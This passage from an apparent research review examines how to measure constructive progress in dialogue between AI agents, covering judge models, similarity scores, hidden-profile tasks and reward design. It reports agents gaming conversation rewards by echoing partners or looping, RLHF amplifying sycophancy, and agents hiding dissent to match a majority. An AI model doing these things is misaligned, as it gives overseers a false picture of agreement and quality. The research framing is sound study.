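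The other datasets are Wikipedia disputes, where the outcome is whether editors called in a mediator, and article-deletion debates, where the outcome is whether the article survived. Neither outcome is the same as progress. Given one dispute that escalated and one that did not, the full set of features ranked them correctly 70.8% of the time, compared with 68.8% for politeness markers alone. But two agents can stay polite and avoid escalation without settling anything.

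Features can also have unexpected meanings. In the conversations about Brexit and the other two topics, higher GPT-4 ratings for argument quality were associated with slightly lower open-mindedness. Zhou and colleagues found that conversations in which people mostly asked questions got low argument ratings, although asking questions may be a sign of an open mind.

### Comparing the course of two conversations

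Averages also ignore the order of events, so they can't distinguish an objection followed by a concession from the reverse. The measure in *A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (Jung, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) takes order into account. A language model summarises how a conversation unfolds, leaving out its topic, and turns the summary into an ordered list of patterns, such as "challenges the claim" or "concedes a point". It then scores from 0 to 1 how well the transcript of a second conversation matches each pattern, in order. The method averages these scores, repeats the process with the two conversations swapped and averages the two results.

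To validate the measure, Jung and colleagues had a language model write conversations from human summaries of online debates. For each of 50 debates, the model wrote one conversation that followed the debate's dynamics and another that followed the dynamics of a debate that ended differently. When the original debate and both conversations had the same topic, the measure identified the better match in 92% of cases. In the hardest test, where only the wrong match shared the original's topic, it was right in 86% of cases. Cosine similarity between transcripts was right in 2% of cases in that test, because it was almost always higher for the conversation on the same topic.

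The measure shows how similar two conversations are, not how good either one is. To score agents with it, a developer would need examples of productive conversations for comparison. The measure grouped 200 debates from a Reddit forum into two clusters. In one, 34% of the conversations changed the original poster's mind, compared with 1% in the other, though a persuasive conversation isn't necessarily right.

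### Useful friction

Interrupting a conversation can sometimes help it make progress. In *The Generative Friction Trilogy*, Nath (2026) trains models to produce "friction", prompts that slow a group down, bring out hidden disagreements or encourage reflection instead of giving the answer. In one task, participants work out the weights of blocks. If someone assumes that the weights increase in steps of 10 grams, a useful prompt leads the group to reconsider that assumption, while a bad one introduces randomness and causes the group to abandon careful reasoning.

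Nath reports that friction can help groups establish common ground faster, but that even the best interventions fail if the collaborators respond badly. They may ignore a prompt or take up only part of it. A measure therefore has to consider how the collaborators respond to an intervention as well as how it is worded.

For the block task, Nath counts the correct statements in the group's final common ground. With a percentage, a group that agreed on only one statement would get a perfect score if that statement was correct. The count fits the definition of constructive progress well because it includes only statements that are both correct and accepted by the group, but it requires an answer key.

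### Asking a language model to judge

The evidence is poor for the simpler method of giving a language model the whole transcript and asking a broad question, such as whether the conversation made progress. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026), four small or mid-sized open models rated 1,636 conversations between strangers. The highest correlation between a model's scores and the speakers' own ratings was 0.32. When two of the models had to choose the better of two conversations, they picked the one shown first about 90% of the time.

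Züfle and colleagues also tested the judges on phone calls in which people booked or changed flights with a human or AI agent. Human raters agreed with one another 84% of the time about which agent had handled the task better. Always choosing the shorter call matched the raters in 65% of cases, and no judge did better.

Stronger models can also be unreliable judges. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's scores on 50 samples correlated with human ratings at only 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that a judge's standards also shift depending on which two answers it is comparing. Having the judge write down its criteria before applying them to every pair reduced the shift substantially.

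Narrower questions seem to work better. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026) tested models in teams with a scripted teammate who caused trouble, for example by pushing for an unsafe shortcut. Judge models gave each message a label from a short list that included "complies", "challenges" and "hedges", and the script used the label to choose the teammate's next line. People chose the same label as the judges for 33 of 40 messages.

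This benchmark uses code, not its judges, to determine whether a model passes, for instance by comparing the team's answer with a key. In conflicts over how to divide something, the leading models reached the best deal for the team only 14% of the time, although they almost always refused unsafe shortcuts. A judge looking only for a courteous settlement might have missed that the deals were poor.

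*Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) similarly has its judge answer one closed question per measure. For some tasks, the judge only names the option the speakers settled on, and software compares it with the real options. A second judge's scores differed from the first judge's by 0.04 on average and ranked the models in the same order. Both judges were Claude models, though, so they may share biases.

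These studies used different conversations and judges, so they do not prove that narrow questions made the difference. Pitre and colleagues provide a closer comparison, because their process metrics also use a judge model, but only to rate the reasoning in single messages. Those metrics matched human preferences better than a judge's overall score did.

None of this research directly tests whether judges mistake politeness for progress. One way to test this would be to make messages more polite without changing their claims or reasons, then check whether the judge's rating of progress rises. The nearest evidence comes from *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), in which a judge model labelled remarks about someone's performance by how direct they were. It recognised all 31 blunt remarks but only one of 14 indirect criticisms. The human labellers had the advantage of knowing the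 speaker's private opinion. For example, they could tell that "It was interesting" was a criticism because the speaker had privately rated the performance 0 out of 3.

A judge reading a conversation between two agents would have no access to their private opinions either. It could mistake a polite, indirect objection for agreement and wrongly count the question as settled. Asking each agent for its stance separately, as Pitre and colleagues do in every round, would help prevent this.

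### One change of mind, with and without a reason

Suppose two agents must decide whether to ship a vaccine on Friday. Both have seen the order. Agent A has also seen the depot's calendar, and agent B has also seen the vaccine's data sheet. In round 1, A strongly disagrees with shipping on Friday (−2) because the depot is closed all weekend, while B strongly agrees (2). A stays at −2 in every round, while B moves to neutral (0) in round 2 and to strong disagreement (−2) in round 3.

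In one version, B says in round 2 that the closure is a problem if the vaccine can't wait at the depot. In round 3, it adds that the data sheet allows only 12 hours without refrigeration. In the other version, B says A has made a great point, and then says it completely agrees. Assume that a judge scores the quality of B's explanations at 0.9 in the first version and 0.1 in the second, and that the uptake classifier gives B's round 2 message the same probabilities as in the earlier example, 0.9 and 0.3.

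| Measure | B gives a reason | B gives no reason |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Yes | Yes |
| Engagement | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Responsiveness | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Influence asymmetry | 1 | 1 |
| Balance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Uptake in round 2 | 0.59 | 0.04 |
| Novelty of B's last message | 1 | 0 |
| Alignment gap | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Consensus, asymmetry and balance are the same in both versions because B's stances are the same. Asymmetry is at its maximum even when B has a good reason to change its mind, so a high value is a poor sign of sycophancy when one agent is right. Engagement and responsiveness differ only because of the judge's quality scores. Stability and agent utility depend on how satisfied the agents say they are, and B might report the same satisfaction in both versions.

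The alignment gap is above 0 even when B gives no reason, because B has heard about the closure, whether or not B considered it. The gap doubles when B tells A about the 12-hour limit. Nath's count of correct statements in the common ground would also be higher in that version. A comparison of conversational dynamics would distinguish the two versions only if the summary mentioned B's reasons. Among the constructiveness features, the version without reasons would probably have more praise and less clarification.

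B could easily improve its scores without reasoning more carefully. If it replied, "Great point, the depot is closed all weekend, so we shouldn't ship on Friday", the uptake classifier would match the reply to A's message and the judge would find a reason in it. Neither measure would show whether B had weighed A's argument or copied it. To find out, a developer could rerun the conversation with A giving a false reason that B's documents contradict, and check whether B repeats it.

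B could also misread the data sheet. If the real limit were 72 hours, every number in the table could stay the same, even novelty, because it measures whether B mentioned the limit, not whether B got it right. The mistake would only show up if someone checked B's statement against the data sheet.

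## Does similarity between partners predict better joint work?

Furuya and Kitagawa tested their score against a vote taken after the models' dialogue ended, and other researchers have mostly compared their measures with people's preferences. A stricter test is to compare how similar partners' messages are with how well the partners do on a joint task. Studies of people come closest to this. Experiments with language models show when similarity helps a group and when it makes the group miss the right answer.

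### Agreeing on words for confidence

People in conversation tend to adopt each other's words, grammar and intonation, which psychologists call alignment. There are good reasons to expect alignment to improve joint work. Fusaroli and Tylén (2015), in *Investigating Conversational Dynamics*, give the example of two people choosing between two options. One is "almost sure" of option 2, and the other "thinks" it could be option 1. They may follow the wrong person, because it is hard to tell who is surer unless both express confidence on the same scale.

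Sixteen pairs of Danish speakers faced this situation about 92 times each. In a darkened room, each person watched their own screen flash two displays of six patches for 85 milliseconds each. One patch in one display had slightly stronger contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained it, and if the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer. The researchers divided the pair's sensitivity to contrast by that of its better member, so a ratio above 1 means the pair did better together than its better member did alone.

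In *Coming to Terms*, Fusaroli, Bahrami and colleagues (2012) found that partners readily adapted to each other's language, but that general alignment had no positive effect on their performance. Alignment of task-relevant vocabulary did correlate strongly with performance. Fusaroli and Tylén, who both worked on that study, later cited it as part of the evidence that indiscriminate alignment can do harm. A correlation across 16 pairs can't show whether shared vocabulary improved the decisions or whether pairs that worked well together also settled on a vocabulary. Still, the result suggests a problem with cosine similarity, which mixes overlap in useful terms with overlap in everything else.

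In their analysis of the same recordings, Fusaroli and Tylén looked for repeated stretches of speech between the two speakers, within one speaker's talk, and across the whole transcript regardless of who was speaking. They intended the whole-transcript measure to capture routines that partners carry out together, such as a question followed by an answer. For word choice, the correlation with performance was 0.50 for repetition between speakers, 0.11 for a single speaker and 0.73 for the whole transcript. Adding repetition between speakers to the whole-transcript measure did not improve the prediction of performance.

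This is weaker evidence against alignment than it looks. The two measures overlap, because a phrase that one speaker copies from the other also counts as repetition in the whole transcript. The sample is small too. The paper reports p = 0.01 for the correlation of 0.50, but with two predictors and 16 pairs, p should be about 0.15.

About halfway through one successful pair's transcript, both partners explain at length that they saw nothing useful. Near the end, one says "up in the left corner" and the other says "yes". The second exchange would probably have a lower cosine similarity than the first, even though the pair had become much more efficient.

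### Similarity at different stages of a job

Partners' similarity can also change with what they are doing. Huang, Borchers and colleagues recorded four pairs of medical residents diagnosing a virtual patient (*Physiological and Semantic Patterns in Medical Teams Using an Intelligent Tutoring System*, 2026). Each pair shared a computer for ordering tests, looking things up and ranking possible diagnoses. The researchers embedded what the residents said and labelled each stretch of talk by its function.

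Cosine similarity between partners was 0.039 higher when they were carrying out steps of the task (p = 0.001) and 0.023 lower when they were recalling what they already knew (p = 0.050). This makes sense because two people ordering a blood test both talk about the test, while two people searching their memories may come up with different things. Similarity was also higher when partners gave each other emotional support.

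Three of the four pairs reached the right diagnosis, but Huang and colleagues did not test whether similarity predicted success, and four pairs would be too few to tell. The study does show how comparing two conversations could mislead, because a pair that spends most of its time executing a plan may score higher than one still working out the plan.

### Redundancy and synergy

Two messages can be alike without being useful, and useful together without being alike. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe a way to make this distinction precise. It starts with mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. The information that two sources X₁ and X₂ carry about a target Y then has four parts:

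I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either source, while synergistic information is available only from both together.

Suppose two agents must work out whether a switch is on or off, and each holds a card marked 0 or 1. In one game, both cards show 1 if the switch is on and 0 if it is off. Either card alone gives the answer, which is worth one bit, so all the information is redundant. In another game, the switch is on if the cards differ and off if they match, a rule known as exclusive-or. If each card is equally likely to be 0 or 1, one card alone leaves the chances at 50–50 and so gives no information about the switch. Only the two cards together give the full bit, so all the information is synergistic.

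Redundancy does not require similarity. If the second card in the first game always showed the opposite of the first, the cards would never match, but either one would still give the answer. Redundancy also protects against loss. If one agent loses its card, the other can still solve the first game but not the second. Riedl and Rosas describe this as a trade-off in which redundancy makes a system robust and synergy lets it do more with the same number of parts. Repeating an important fact in a conversation can likewise keep it from being missed.

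The split depends on how one defines redundancy. A common rule sets it equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Suppose the target consists of two unrelated facts and each agent knows a different one. Each agent has one bit, so intuitively both bits are unique. The rule instead counts one bit as redundant and the other as synergistic, so two agents that merely bring different facts would appear both to share information and to have a joint effect.

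### A game that identical players rarely win

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for synergy in a guessing game. Ten agents each choose a whole number from 0 to 50, trying to make the sum equal a hidden target. After each round they learn only whether the group's total was too high or too low. They don't know how many players there are or what the others guessed.

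Ten identical agents all make the same guess, so their total is always a multiple of ten. If the target is 65, they can swing forever between 60, when they all guess 6, and 70, when they all guess 7. The group succeeds if five agents guess 6 and five guess 7. The agents therefore need to respond to the same feedback while differing from each other.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them. The proportion of groups that found the target did not differ reliably between prompts.

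To measure synergy, Riedl took two agents at a time and calculated how well their current guesses jointly predicted both of their next guesses, beyond what either guess predicted alone. One control shuffled guesses between agents within a round, which keeps the group's total but destroys any stable roles. The other shuffled across time and was meant to break the coordination between agents. About 32% of groups showed significant synergy. The share was 37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% with the third prompt.

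The rule for defining redundancy makes these percentages hard to interpret. The target is both agents' next guesses, so if each agent's next guess depends only on its own last one, the calculation can show synergy between agents that ignore each other. A control that keeps each agent's own sequence intact would detect this, and the paper's main text describes the time shuffle that way. But the appendix describes reordering whole rounds in short blocks, which also disrupts each agent's own sequence.

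A stricter control compares the agents with simulated players that use binary search without coordinating. A version of this test that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two found significant synergy only with the third prompt (p = 0.025). This fits Riedl's conclusion that telling agents to think about each other produces more purposeful coordination, although the result varied with the method of analysis.

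Riedl then found that neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Each additional unit of redundancy multiplied the odds ratio for a unit of synergy by about 1.27 (e^0.24). Groups did better when their members shared a direction and also made different contributions. Riedl also tested whether the third prompt improved performance by raising synergy, but the result fell just short of significance (p = 0.053).

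The agents in this game never exchanged messages, so the coefficient isn't direct evidence about dialogue. But the reason identical players fail also applies to dialogue. If two partners would make the same contribution, the second adds little except a backup in case the first is missed. If they would make different contributions but also have different aims, those contributions may not fit together.

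Applying the decomposition itself to conversations would be difficult. Researchers would need a target, such as the right answer, and a way to sort messages into a few categories. They would also need many conversations to estimate the probabilities, because a single conversation of ten messages has too few examples. Riedl and Rosas note that the full decomposition becomes impractical to calculate with six or more sources.

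### Facts that only one agent holds

A hidden-profile task directly tests whether a group combines what its members know through conversation. Each member gets some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The shared facts favour a wrong answer, and only the private ones reveal the right one. A group that reaches agreement based only on the shared facts will therefore usually be wrong. Social psychologists have used such tasks since the 1980s.

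*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a collection of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must evacuate to West City, East Town or North Hill. All four know that West City has hotels with supplies, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill.

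One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck. The two river facts rule out the bridge only when combined, and the other two facts cast similar doubt on the tunnel. The right answer is North Hill, which can still be reached by road.

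An exchange in which two agents praise West City's hotels would probably have a higher cosine similarity than one in which they mention the river and the dam, but only the second brings them closer to the answer.

Across 15 models, agents that each held only some of the facts were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Part of this gap comes from how the tasks were chosen. Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write most of them and kept those that it could solve with all the facts but not with only some. Other models still had large gaps, and so did people on three of the tasks.

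In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) later used the same tasks with newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which spoke in a fixed order in the ordinary discussions. The table gives the average percentage of individual answers that were right.

| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1, 3 tasks | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
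| Gemini-2.5-Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 65 tasks | 15.8 | 47.4 | 93.3 |

Talking helped every group in the table, so the conversations made some progress. But the newer DeepSeek model gained less from talking than Gemini-2.5-Pro, although both could solve nearly all the tasks when they had the facts.

Li and colleagues found that the agents failed mainly by leaving out facts they had. When they made every agent state all its facts in the first round, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 17.3% to 98.2%. A gentler procedure raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 80.0% without telling the agents that their information differed. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading answer might be wrong. The agents then weighed the evidence and voted.

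Longer dialogues did not reliably improve accuracy. On the three initial tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10.8% after five rounds to 23.3% after 15, then dropped to 13.3% after 20.

Disagreement was not consistently helpful either. When one of four GPT-4.1 agents was told to dissent, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 49.2%, but the same change reduced Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy from 88.9% to 30.6%. These tests used few tasks, but the opposite results make it doubtful that any fixed amount of disagreement is right for every model.

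### Steering a discussion towards missing facts

Babu and colleagues built a system, also called *Consilience*, to steer such discussions. After each message, it estimates how certain the group is and how much its members disagree. It also estimates, partly with a language model, whether the message repeated something or added relevant evidence. It then picks an agent to challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or contribute a new fact.

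One of the system's signals could serve as an alarm for empty agreement:

premature consensus = p × (1 − G)

Here p is the group's average confidence in its leading answer, and G, from 0 to 1, is how much new evidence the last message brought. The signal is active only early in the discussion, when p is above 0.7 and G is below 0.3. If the agents are 90% confident after a message with an evidence score of 0.1, the signal is 0.81. Computing it doesn't require an answer key, but the agents must report their confidence and a model must recognise new evidence.

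Averaged over 15 models, the groups' final votes were correct in 28.5% of tasks after fixed-order discussion and in 84.3% when simple rules based on these signals steered the discussion. Groups that had all the facts but no discussion reached 73.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved every task with the rules.

Babu and colleagues also trained small networks to choose the interventions. The version given only certainty and disagreement had the lowest accuracy. The version given only repetition, new evidence and premature consensus was about as accurate as the one given every input. Whether agents agreed was therefore a less useful signal than whether they had brought up anything new.

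The improvement may have come more from the requests than from the measurements, though. Choosing at random among the interventions that the system classified as acceptable also worked well, and removing the intervention that asks a quiet agent for facts hurt results the most. Agents who are repeatedly told to share what they know may do well even if the requests are imperfectly timed. The experiment therefore supports measuring new evidence but does not establish how accurate the scores were.

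### Agents that keep their doubts to themselves

A group can also lose the right answer after one of its members has found it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a group choosing between a right and a wrong answer. With probability c, an agent that privately disagrees with the majority agrees with it in public. If it does, it also adopts the majority's answer in private with probability a. If it states its own view instead, the visible disagreement can lead agents to reconsider. The number γ is the rate at which reconsidering corrects agents minus the rate at which it misleads them.

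When almost everyone is wrong, the share of agents with the right answer changes each round by a factor of

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The share grows if this factor is above 1, or equivalently if c is less than γ / (γ + a). For example, with a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, the critical rate is about 0.55. The right answer then spreads if agents withhold their dissent 40% of the time (a factor of 1.16) but dies out if they withhold it 70% of the time (a factor of 0.83).

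Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models on hidden-profile tasks. In each round, they asked every agent for its answer in a separate query and told it that nobody else would see the reply. As the model predicts, discussion helped less the more withholding exceeded the critical rate. An instruction to answer honestly reduced withholding, and one that stressed cohesion increased it.

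Models that reason before answering withheld less, but they also privately adopted the majority's answer more often. Discussion helped more when their reasoning was switched off. Speaking openly isn't enough if agents stop considering minority answers.

In a follow-up with four models, making agents always follow the majority in public nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Stopping agents from hiding their disagreement helped only GPT-4o-mini, the one model whose public and private answers had differed. Agents in the main experiment could post only a recommendation and at most one clue per round, so free conversation might give a minority more chance to persuade.

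A measure that reads only the messages would therefore miss any disagreement that the agents keep private.

### Mixing different models

Furuya and Kitagawa assumed that similar models talk more productively. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from groups of three agents solving versions of the Wason selection task, in which they choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Some groups used copies of one model, and others mixed models from a set of four. Each agent answered alone before the discussion, and its score was the share of cards it judged correctly.

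Mixing models increased the average improvement from discussion because it produced more varied first answers, which gave groups more chances to correct errors. Once the analysis accounted for this variety, the number of different models had no detectable effect of its own. Mixing also made groups more likely to end up below their best member's first score, since varied answers gave them more chances to abandon a right answer.

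The effect of discussion depended on the agents' first answers. When no agent started with the right answer, average scores rose by 9.9 percentage points if all three first answers were the same and by 17.7 points if all three differed. When all three agents started with the right answer, discussion lowered the average by 10.5 points, so initial agreement did not prevent a loss even when the agents were right.

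Tak and colleagues compared the agents with 500 human group chats. The agents followed majorities more often, converged earlier and were less likely to bring up a card that only one member had chosen. Discussion raised the average score in 63.8% of human groups, but only 18.4% finished above their best member's first score. Several groups of models did so more often than the human groups did, including groups of three Qwen3-14B agents, at 49.7%. Whether a discussion counts as a success can therefore depend on whether it is compared with the average member or the best one.

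### How to validate a progress measure

These experiments suggest a way to test whether a high score goes with better joint work. Researchers would give pairs of models fixed tasks with known answers, run each pair on each task many times, and check whether successful conversations score higher than the others.

The set of tasks should include hidden-profile tasks, because they separate what the partners can work out from what they tell each other. Used alone, these tasks would favour measures of novelty, since new facts nearly always help in them. The set should also include tasks where the shared facts already point to the right answer and tasks where some private facts are misleading. Measures that reward every new fact or penalise every early agreement would then sometimes be wrong.

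The study should measure what the conversation added. Each agent would answer privately before and after talking, and copies of the same models would revise their answers alone with the same number of tokens. This comparison is needed because Bertalanič and Fortuna found that much of the apparent benefit of debate came from a second attempt and a vote. The researchers would report the improvement over both the average and the best first answer.

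The fairest comparison is between two conversations by the same pair of models on the same task, one that ended with the right answer and one that did not. This holds topic and model family constant. Researchers can control for length by fixing the number of exchanges and matching the conversations by word count. They would need about 200 independent comparisons to distinguish, with 80% power, a measure that picks the successful conversation 60% of the time from guessing.

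Scoring has to be blind. The researchers would fix the formula, the embedding model and any thresholds before seeing the outcomes. The people or models rating the conversations would not know which models took part or whether they succeeded. The raters also shouldn't see the final decision, because they could raise the score when they recognise a right answer. A judge model might still solve the task from the facts in the transcript. To check for this, researchers could ask it for the answer separately and see whether its progress score predicts success better than its answer does.

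Researchers should compare any complicated measure with simple scores on the same conversations, including word count, cumulative similarity, mean similarity and the similarity of messages from mismatched conversations. The added complexity isn't justified if the measure does no better than word count across conversations of different lengths.

Even if a score predicts success well, it could be measuring some other feature of successful conversations, so researchers should also test it by changing the messages deliberately. They could replace a reply with a paraphrase of the partner's message, swap a true fact for a false one of the same length, or make both agents disclose everything they know. The score should fall after either of the first two changes and rise after the third on hidden-profile tasks, where Li and colleagues found a large gain in accuracy.

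A measure for choosing teams needs a separate test because it must rank pairs of models instead of conversations by one pair. Each model appears in several pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Researchers should set the measure's parameters on some model families and test it on pairs from others. A measure that passes the test on repeated conversations and fails this one could still help an operator spot a stalled conversation, but Furuya and Kitagawa's buyer could not use it to choose a team.

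## What happens when the measure becomes a reward or a rule for choosing teams?

A score can describe existing conversations well and still be a bad target for training. To describe them, it only has to rank replies that models already write. Training on the score makes models write more of whatever scores highest, so replies that score higher than they should can become common, even if they were once too rare to affect the description much.

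### How training finds the weak spot

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this effect for models that agree with a user's false beliefs. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. People compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then shifts the language model towards replies with a high predicted reward. In an idealised version, it multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the training, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. It follows that

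change in how often a behaviour occurs = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Here g is 1 for replies that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest, Z is the average of e^(βr), and the covariance is taken over the replies of the untrained model. A behaviour becomes more common exactly when replies that show it have a higher average e^(βr) than those that don't. When β is large, the highest rewards get nearly all the weight in these averages. So sycophancy can become more common even if sycophantic replies score worse on average, provided enough of them are among the highest-scoring replies.

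The researchers tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user pushed for a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled N replies and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement became more common on those questions as N grew, and less common on the others.

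The theorem holds for any reward and any behaviour, so it can be applied with cumulative similarity as the reward and echo as the behaviour. This is an inference, since Shapira and colleagues studied learned rewards and users' beliefs. Suppose half of a model's replies build on the partner's message, 45% drift off topic and 5% echo it. With the cosines from the test dialogues, these replies score 0.64, 0 and 1 respectively. On average, the score separates helpful replies from unhelpful ones fairly well, at 0.64 against 0.10. The table gives the percentage of each kind of reply under different amounts of optimisation.

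| Optimisation | Building | Drift | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Training, β = 3 | 70 | 9 | 21 |
| Training, β = 10 | 21 | 0 | 79 |
| Best of 4 replies | 77 | 4 | 19 |
| Best of 30 replies | 21 | 0 | 79 |

Mild optimisation helps because it removes drift, but stronger optimisation leads the models to repeat each other instead of building on each other's ideas. If the embeddings lie in a narrow cone that shrinks every difference between cosine similarities to a quarter of its size, training needs four times the reward weight β to have the same effect. The cone doesn't affect picking the best of N, which depends only on the order of the scores.

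Besides echoing, a pair trained to raise the sum could learn never to write the stop phrase, because every further exchange adds to the total. Furuya and Kitagawa's formula compares each of the first speaker's messages only with the reply to it, so the second speaker could get a perfect score by copying every message it receives, starting with the stock invitation.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement is

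λ = (1/β) ln(average e^(βr) of agreeing replies / average e^(βr) of other replies)

or zero if this is negative. For a model that only builds and echoes, the corresponding penalty on an echo is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The difficulty is in recognising one. Shapira and colleagues warn that any practical detector of agreement makes mistakes, which training can exploit. A model penalised for copying its partner's words, for example, might learn to paraphrase them. The same caution applies to the path features that Gooding and Grefenstette propose as a reward, because their accuracy on existing conversations doesn't show what a model would learn from them.

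### Rewarding distance instead

Rewarding dissimilarity is an older idea than the current language models. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, worked with a small neural network that had learned to converse from subtitles. When two copies talked to each other, they soon fell into loops, such as saying "See you later" back and forth. To prevent this, the researchers let two simulated agents talk and rewarded each message with

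reward = 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃

The first term, r₁, is for ease of answering. It is high when the original network is unlikely to respond to the message with one of eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea". The second rewards new information:

r₂ = −ln cos(h₁, h₂)

where h₁ and h₂ are the network's vectors for two consecutive messages from the same agent. The third term, r₃, is for coherence. It adds the log-probability of the message given the previous two to the log-probability of the partner's message given this one, each divided by the number of words.

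In the test dialogues, r₂ is 0 for both echo and contradiction, because each speaker keeps sending the same message. It is 0.45 for building and has no upper limit for drift, which is why the reward needs a coherence term. But r₂ doesn't compare the two speakers. If one makes a new point each time and the other repeats it, both score 0.45. The coherence term might even give the repeater a higher score, since a message is easy to predict from a copy of it.

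The trained agents' conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 3.40 for the model they started from. This is weak evidence of better conversation, because a conversation ended when an agent gave a dull reply or mostly repeated its own last message, and the reward penalised both. Human judgements are better evidence. When judges compared simulated five-turn conversations, they preferred the trained agents in 72% of cases and the starting model in 12%. When they compared single replies, they preferred the trained agents in 40% of cases and the starting model in 36%, so the benefit appeared mainly over a whole conversation.

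The trained agents also found ways around the reward. They tended to end their messages with a question, which makes a dull answer less likely. When asked for its full name, the model replied, "What's yours?" Two agents could ask each other's name and age in an endless cycle, because r₂ checks only one message back and doesn't detect longer loops. At other times they switched to a less relevant topic. Li and colleagues describe a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition, and acknowledge that a hand-written reward can't cover everything that makes a conversation good.

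Kong and colleagues tried a similar approach in 2026 as one of their attempts to widen conversations among three agents. At each step, a Qwen model with seven billion parameters wrote six candidate messages, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the six. Leaving out a small constant, the reward was

reward = 0.7 ln(1 − recent similarity) + 0.3 ln(1 − early similarity)

Recent similarity covers the previous two rounds and the other agents' messages in the current round, while early similarity covers the first three rounds. The reward has no term for coherence. A separate penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

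Across three runs of 200 rounds, training raised the average distance from the first ten rounds by 0.40. It raised the average distance from the second ten rounds by only 0.09, which could have been chance. The agents had moved far from their starting point early on and then mostly stayed close to their new position. The runs also moved further apart, by 0.26 on average, but only because each had degenerated into its own repetitive and often nonsensical text. In one run, the agents wrote little except variants of "next step" in English, Chinese and fragments of code.

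Li and colleagues gave coherence half the weight in their reward, which may have protected their agents from a similar failure. But their simulated conversations were only a few turns long and they used a very different network, so the comparison doesn't show that a coherence term would have prevented the failure in Kong and colleagues' runs.

### Agreement as a training signal

Rewarding agreement works best when models are rewarded for reaching the same answer rather than for wording their messages alike. Two models can reach the same answer by different arguments, so this reward doesn't directly favour models that repeat each other.

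Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, tested agreement as a training signal with Multi-Agent Consensus Alignment, which needs no answer key. Three copies of a model debate a question. The method then sorts their responses by whether they support the majority answer and trains the model to be more likely to write responses like those that do.

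The four models had between two and eight billion parameters. After training, the majority answer of three debating copies of the largest, a Llama model, was right on 59.7% of competition mathematics problems, up from 32.8%, and on 81.9% of school word problems, up from 74.0%. In one variant of the method, the debating Llama copies scored 44.8% on the competition problems with majority answers as labels and 48.6% with true answers as labels. On the word problems, they scored 84.2% with majority answers and 83.2% with true ones.

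Samanta and colleagues also used a similar method to train the models on the majority vote among independent first answers. In all eight combinations of model and test, a single copy improved more when trained on the debate data than on these votes. The debate data also included the other copies' reasoning in the prompt, so the larger improvement did not necessarily come from better majority answers.

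Some of the improvement came from finishing answers properly. The researchers limited responses to 256 tokens, and training one small Qwen model on word problems cut its share of unreadable answers from 13.8% to 0.6%. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the same model scored 0.5% before training and gained at most 16.3 points, which still left it below the 25% expected from guessing. But the improvements persisted when the researchers removed the length limit, so the models had learned more than how to be brief.

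### When consensus tracks truth

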